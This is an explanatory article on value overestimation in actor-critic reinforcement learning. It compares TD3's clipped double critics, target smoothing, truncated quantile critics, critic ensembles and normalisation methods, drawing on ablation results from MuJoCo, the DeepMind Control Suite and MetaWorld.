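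The link between overestimation and returns is clearest on Ant. The version without a second critic scores 850, the Double DQN version 1,092, the double Q-learning version 2,446 and full TD3 4,185. In bias measurements on other tasks, Double DQN overestimated about as much as DDPG, double Q-learning overestimated less, and clipped double Q-learning greatly reduced the bias. The returns on Ant follow the same order. This pattern does not hold on HalfCheetah, where the Double DQN version scores highest.

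On Ant, the second critic alone raises DDPG's return from 564 to 3,819, 90% of the way to full TD3's return. On Hopper, it raises the return only from 1,062 to 1,134, and smoothing alone lowers it. Using both raises the return to 2,407, and adding delayed updates raises it to 3,305. The remedies seem to depend on each other on Hopper, perhaps because the errors that remain when only one is used are enough to mislead the actor.

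Removing target policy smoothing lowers performance by 28% on Hopper, 12% on Walker2d, 6% on HalfCheetah and 1% on Ant. The effect shrinks as the number of action dimensions, d, grows, although under the formula for a narrow peak, smoothing would remove more of the error when d is large. This may be because the critics' errors are broad slopes or ridges rather than peaks that are narrow in every direction.

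Smoothing may also help by favouring actions that still work when disturbed, a benefit that has little to do with false peaks. Fujimoto and colleagues note that learning the value of a noisy policy has this effect. It should be useful for a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over.

Removing delayed updates also has its largest effect on Hopper, where returns fall by 27%. Returns fall by 10% on Ant and rise slightly on the other two tasks.

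The Hopper and Walker2d figures should be treated with some caution. Ball and Roberts write that their code, unlike the original TD3 code, does not discard failed runs, and suggest that this may explain why their scores are not always higher, especially on these two less stable tasks. If failed ablation runs were also discarded, the averages would leave out some of the failures that the remedies are supposed to prevent.

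Later experiments support using a second critic. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) combines a different kind of actor with critics that predict a distribution of returns. Removing clipped double Q-learning clearly lowered performance on three locomotion tasks. *ADDQ* (2025) compared ways of using two critics in a distributional version of SAC. Evaluating actions with a separate critic was not enough, but taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates greatly improved performance. These results confirm that the minimum is useful in other algorithms. Because both comparisons measure returns, they don't show how much of the gain comes from reducing the actor's exploitation of the critic.

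## What do these two remedies cost, and where are they not enough?

Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates lowers the training target whenever the critics disagree, even in states where the actor has not exploited either critic. The remedy can therefore replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

### How low the minimum goes

The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

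min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

For normally distributed errors with mean zero, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, half the distance between the two critics' estimates averages σ√((1 − ρ)/π), or the 0.56σ√(1 − ρ) shortfall given earlier. Bootstrapping multiplies this shortfall just as it multiplies an overestimate. With σ = 1, γ = 0.99 and independent errors at every next state, the bias at the stored actions settles at −56, or at −18 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Real critics should have a smaller bias on familiar data, because training towards the same targets reduces their disagreement.

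The actor's exploitation raises the value estimates and taking the minimum lowers them, but the two effects needn't cancel. The actor can exploit only errors in the critic's slope, whereas the minimum lowers the estimate whenever the critics disagree, even if the cause is a constant error that leaves the slope unchanged.

In the quadratic example with slope errors of 0.4 or −0.4, the average error in TD3's target was zero for any number of action dimensions. Now suppose each critic also has a constant error in each state, drawn independently with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. The average errors in the target become:

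| Action dimensions | One critic | Two critics, slope errors only | Two critics, slope and constant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 3 | +0.24 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 6 | +0.48 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 17 | +1.36 | 0 | about 0 |

With seventeen dimensions, the actor's choice of action raises critic 1's estimate so far above critic 2's that the minimum nearly always comes from critic 2, whose errors average zero. The two estimates are closer together with one dimension, so the minimum often comes from whichever critic has the lower constant error. At γ = 0.99 and d = 1, adding the second critic changes the settled bias from about +8 to about −19. These numbers are invented, and a smaller constant error would do less damage, but they show how the second critic can do more harm in a small action space, where there is less exploitation to offset.

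### Are low estimates harmless?

Fujimoto and colleagues preferred low estimates to high ones because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error. When an agent tries an overrated action, the new data can correct the critic. But the agent may never try an underrated action, so that error can persist.

Suppose an action leads to an unfamiliar state worth 50, which the two critics estimate at 52 and 35. The target uses the lower estimate, 35. Another action leads to a familiar state worth 40, which both critics estimate correctly. The critics learn a higher value for the second action, so the agent collects little data about the unfamiliar state and the disagreement persists. Exploration noise may eventually bring the agent to the unfamiliar state, but the actor's update does not steer it there.

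Saglam and colleagues had measured TD3 estimates that fell below the returns, with a shortfall that kept growing in Ant. Ling Pan, Qingpeng Cai and Longbo Huang also reported in 2020 that TD3 can have a large underestimation bias. They replaced the next-state value in the target with a softmax, a weighted average over several actions in which higher values count for more:

Σ e^(βQ(a)) Q(a) / Σ e^(βQ(a))

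The softmax-weighted average equals the plain average at β = 0 and approaches the maximum as β grows. If two actions near the actor's choice have values of 10 and 12, the plain average is 11 and the softmax average with β = 1 is 11.76. Combined with the minimum of two critics, a softmax can recover part of the value that the minimum removes. But it also gives more weight to a false peak among the sampled actions, which target policy smoothing would average away. Pan and colleagues reported better returns than TD3 with this combination.

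### Dropping the highest predictions

The minimum is also hard to adjust finely, because it can only be taken over a whole number of critics. Kuznetsov and colleagues developed a method with finer control, Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC), which trains each of five critics to predict 25 equally likely returns for an action instead of a single average. TQC pools the critics' predictions for the next action, drops the highest few and uses the rest in the target.

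If the pooled predictions were 30, 35, 40, 45 and 100, their average would be 50, and dropping the highest would lower it to 37.5. The actor still maximises the average of all the predictions. Kuznetsov and colleagues left that average untruncated because the critics had already learned from truncated targets, and truncating again would apply the same correction twice. Truncation removes high predictions whether they are errors or reflect real high returns that occur only sometimes, so it also penalises actions with uncertain outcomes.

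They measured the bias directly in their test problem, which has one state and one action dimension. Its reward curve has three peaks, the highest at an action of about 0.31, and each of the 50 recorded rewards includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The next state is always the same, so an error at the policy's chosen action enters every target. If that action's recorded reward is 0.25 too high and the critic fits the data exactly, the critic overrates the action by 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25.

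Kuznetsov and colleagues compared averaging 3 to 50 critics, taking the minimum of 2 to 10 critics, and truncating 0 to 16 of the 25 predictions. Over 100 runs, truncation could achieve the smallest bias and the least variable errors, and smaller errors generally went with better action choices. So even with one action dimension, the bias is large enough for the choice of correction to matter. However, the test chose actions by exhaustive search over a fine grid, so it doesn't show how much of the error a gradient-trained actor would have found.

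On the standard robots, they chose the number of dropped predictions separately for each task. The returns are averages over ten runs.

| Task | d | Dropped per critic, out of 25 | TD3 | SAC | TQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 5 | 3,310 | 2,860 | 3,710 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0 | 15,120 | 12,410 | 18,090 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 2 | 5,110 | 5,760 | 7,030 |
| Ant | 8 | 2 | 5,680 | 6,160 | 8,010 |
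| Humanoid | 17 | 2 | 5,400 | 7,760 | 9,540 |

In these five tasks, the best amount of pessimism does not rise with the number of action dimensions, d. Hopper, which has the fewest, needed the strongest correction, and HalfCheetah needed none. In the TD3 ablations, removing the second critic likewise nearly halved the return on Hopper and made no clear difference on HalfCheetah.

TQC's advantage over TD3 and SAC is harder to interpret because it also uses more and larger critics and a setting tuned for each task. TQC is also slower. On Walker2d, 1,000 training steps took 32.4 seconds with five critics, compared with 9.5 seconds for SAC.

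### Adjusting the correction during training

Several methods try to avoid this tuning. Dorka and colleagues set TQC's truncation during training by comparing the critic's values with recent measured returns. Others adjust how strongly disagreement between critics lowers the target:

target value = average of the critics − β × their standard deviation

With two critics, β = 1 gives the minimum of their estimates and β = 0 gives the average. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested two methods that adjust β. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism switches β between 0 and 1 according to which setting has earned more reward, and it worked well on the DeepMind Control Suite. Generalized Pessimism Learning estimates the critic's error and changes β to offset it. This targets the bias more directly, but it was the least reliable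 correction they tried.

Reward may be easier to use than an estimate of the critic's error. That estimate is itself learned and can be wrong, whereas the reward-based method only requires finding out which setting works better.

### Errors that all the critics share

A correction based on disagreement between critics cannot detect an error that they all make. SAC's actor is trained to increase the minimum of two critics' value estimates, so it still follows a false slope that both critics share.

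Taking the minimum over critics still leaves some overestimation, as a version of the quadratic example with one action dimension shows. Suppose all critics share a slope error of 0.3 and each adds its own error of plus or minus 0.1, so the total slope error is 0.4 or 0.2. An actor that maximizes a single critic with a slope error of 0.4 reaches an action whose value is overestimated by 0.08. If a second critic has a slope error of 0.2, an actor that maximizes the minimum of the two moves to 0.1, where even the lower estimate is 0.02 too high. Adding more critics can't reduce this, because none has a slope error below 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the remaining 0.02 builds up to a bias of about 2.

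Each additional critic lowers the minimum when the critics' errors are independent. The average shortfall is 0.56σ with two critics, 1.16σ with five and 1.54σ with ten. Past a certain point, extra critics increase underestimation without further reducing exploitation.

Kuznetsov and colleagues varied how many critics SAC takes the minimum over, but could not improve on SAC's published results with either the usual network size or a larger one. An and colleagues benefited from using hundreds of critics, but only on fixed datasets.

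Real critics also have errors they don't share. In TQC with two critics, about 65% of the predictions dropped at a given state and action came from one critic, but over whole batches each critic supplied about half of those dropped. The two critics were too high at different states and actions, and a second critic can help with errors of this kind.

REDQ, which Xinyue Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains ten critics and computes the target for each update from the minimum of two chosen at random. Underestimation therefore stays at the level for two critics instead of growing as critics are added. An error specific to one critic affects only some of the targets, but an error that all ten share remains in every target.

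### Keeping the critic's features on a sphere

A different kind of remedy restricts the critic. The last layer of a typical critic computes a weighted sum of features, Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ is the vector that the earlier layers produce. An unfamiliar action can produce a much longer φ than any action in the data, and so a much higher value. Hussing and colleagues divided φ by its length, so that its length is always 1. The magnitude of the critic's value then cannot exceed the length of w, however unusual the action.

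Normalisation also weakens the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues described, in which an update at a stored state-action pair x raises the value of the next pair x* faster than the value of x itself. For the last layer's weights, the kernel k is the dot product of two feature vectors. When these vectors lie on the unit sphere, k(x, x) is 1 and k(x*, x) is at most 1. Because the discount γ is below 1, γk(x*, x) stays below k(x, x), so a single transition cannot make its own error grow through these weights.

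In the one-weight example, the stored action of 0.5 and the actor's action of 1 both produce a normalised feature of 1. The value is w, the target is 0.99w, and training shrinks w instead of inflating it. (This critic can no longer tell the two actions apart, which is less of a problem when there are hundreds of features.)

Values can still diverge with normalised features, because the earlier layers also learn, the length of w can grow, and two transitions can together cause divergence that neither would cause alone. Suppose two stored pairs have normalised features (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), both lead to a next pair with features (1, 0), all rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the second weight is zero and the first is not, both stored values are 0.1w₁ and both targets are 0.99w₁. The updates to the second weight cancel and those to the first add up, so the values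 diverge even though every feature vector has length 1.

The method worked well on Finger-spin, where taking the minimum of two critics had not prevented SAC's values from exploding. With normalised features, the values stayed at about a tenth of the undiscounted return after 100,000 updates on 1,000 samples, which is the right size for γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps. Two standard regularisers, weight decay and dropout, reduced the divergence but didn't eliminate it.

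SAC learned nothing on the dog tasks, which have 38 action dimensions, even when Hussing and colleagues periodically restarted its networks from random weights. With normalised features, it performed very well at one update per environment step, and at eight updates with restarts it was competitive with TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model of the environment. This suggests that instability in the critic was a major obstacle, though the experiment doesn't separate exploitation by the actor from other causes of instability.

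Removing the second critic from the normalised agent stopped it from getting stuck on hopper-hop, a Control Suite task with four action dimensions, and it then outperformed ordinary SAC with restarts. But using a single critic helped in only a few tasks and made learning unstable in some others. Hussing and colleagues conclude that the bias from selecting high estimates and the runaway growth of values are probably separate problems that need separate remedies.

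A stable critic wasn't enough to fix everything either. Across 15 Control Suite tasks, the normalised agent did slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with eight. Restarting only the actor recovered much of the lost performance, so part of the remaining problem was in the actor.

### When normalisation makes the minimum harmful

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, is a more common way to control the features. The values in a normalised layer of 256 units form a vector of length about 16. If that layer feeds the output, the critic's value can't exceed about 16 times the length of w. Common implementations also learn a scaling factor for each unit, which can loosen this limit, so Hussing and colleagues chose the stricter unit sphere.

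Nauman and colleagues tested how normalisation interacts with the minimum by combining three groups of remedies in SAC. One group corrected the critic's values, one restrained the network, and one preserved its ability to learn. They ran each of the 64 resulting designs ten times on seven Control Suite tasks and seven MetaWorld tasks that involve manipulating objects with a robot arm. They tested the designs with two updates per environment step and with 16.

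Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than any of the corrections designed to do so, including the minimum. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input, was also more effective than those corrections. When an agent already had normalisation or periodic restarts, correcting the critic's values as well often lowered its returns.

Taking the minimum helped in Control Suite locomotion but significantly reduced returns in MetaWorld. Overestimation was much more common than underestimation in the Control Suite runs, while the two were about equally common in most MetaWorld tasks. Lowering every target therefore makes sense in the Control Suite but is likely to do harm in most MetaWorld tasks.

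Normalisation and restarts could repair the harm that the minimum did in quadruped-run, but not in hopper-hop. Two studies have now found that the minimum hurts a hopping robot, although it clearly helps in Gymnasium's Hopper, which has a very similar robot. One likely reason is that a fall ends the episode in Gymnasium's version but not in the Control Suite's. Caution about risky actions therefore protects many future rewards in Gymnasium, whereas in the Control Suite a fall loses much less reward, and too much caution may keep the agent from discovering how to hop. The two tasks differ by only one action dimension, so d is unlikely to explain the opposite results.

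Across all the study's runs on both benchmarks, except in the dog tasks, high overestimation was more strongly associated with low returns than any other measured quantity. Unstable training could cause both, so this doesn't prove that overestimation caused the low returns. In the dog tasks, the size of the critic's gradients predicted returns better than overestimation did, and the choice of value correction made little difference once the agent had layer normalisation and restarts.

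Layer normalisation performed very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation did better. In a small test with camera images (only three runs per task), layer normalisation lowered the average return on acrobot-swingup from 172.9 to 87.6 and raised it on hopper-hop from 74.6 to 116.3.

### What recent algorithms keep

FastTD3, the parallel-simulation version of TD3, still trains two critics. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, compared using the minimum of the two critics' estimates with using their average, and found that the minimum generally did better. They contrast this with an earlier report that the average does better with layer normalisation, which their networks lack. They recommend choosing between the minimum and the average for each task. Adding layer normalisation slowed their training without a significant gain.

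FastTD3 suggests that parallel simulation already supplies enough varied data to keep the critic stable. The algorithm makes only two to eight updates for every 128 to 4,096 new transitions, so errors in the critic have little time to grow before new data arrive. If this is right, normalisation matters most where data are scarce.

*XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) shows what normalisation can add when an agent makes more updates per transition. It extends SAC with three changes to the critic. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using the whole batch of samples, and weight normalisation returns each layer's weights to a fixed length after every update. The critic also outputs probabilities for 101 possible returns instead of a single number, and is trained with a cross-entropy loss.

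The cross-entropy loss limits the effect of large errors. With a squared error, a target that is 1,000 too high produces a gradient at the critic's output 1,000 times as large as a target that is 1 too high. Palenicek and colleagues prove that with cross-entropy the size of this gradient never exceeds √2, whatever the target. An inflated target can still bias the critic's estimates, but it can't cause one enormous update. The fixed list of possible returns also caps the critic's values. Like the clipping in TD7, this cap prevents runaway growth but doesn't correct overestimates below it.

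Across 55 tasks, removing any one of the three changes significantly lowered performance. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation lowered it the most, and removing weight normalisation lowered it the least. XQC has roughly 4.5 times fewer parameters than SimbaV2, a 2025 algorithm that also normalises onto a sphere, and performed about as well on average. The analysis behind XQC concerns how easily the critic's loss can be optimised, so the gain may not come from the actor exploiting the critic less.

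*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas and keeps two critics. It bounds the lengths of the weights and features, confines the predicted returns to a range from −5 to 5, and scales rewards to fit. It makes two updates per 1,024 new transitions. In their ablations, Kim and colleagues found that training became more stable as they added components one at a time to a plain network. They did not test the finished algorithm with a single critic, so it is unclear whether the second critic is essential there or was just carried over from SAC.

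FlashSAC learned reliably in several tasks where FastTD3 failed or did badly, including walking with a four-legged robot (12 action dimensions) and pulling a cube with a robot arm (eight). Two critics and a fixed range of returns were therefore not always enough for good performance, even with eight action dimensions. But the algorithms also differ in network size, exploration and batch size, and the comparison reports returns, so it can't show that FastTD3's actor exploited its critics.

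FlashSAC has no separate smoothing noise, because SAC's random actions already smooth the target. Its entropy bonus is tuned toward a standard deviation of 0.15 in each action dimension, between SAC's usual 0.09 and TD3's 0.2. Kim and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.25 on four tasks with 16 to 37 action dimensions, and the final scores were similar.

If narrow false peaks were the main problem, results should have varied greatly across that range. By the earlier formula, a peak of width 0.2 in 16 dimensions keeps 62% of its height at the lowest setting and less than 0.1% at the highest. The normalised critics may have had few such peaks, or the peaks may have done little harm. But the setting also controls how much the agent explores, so a benefit from smoothing could have offset a loss from noisier actions.
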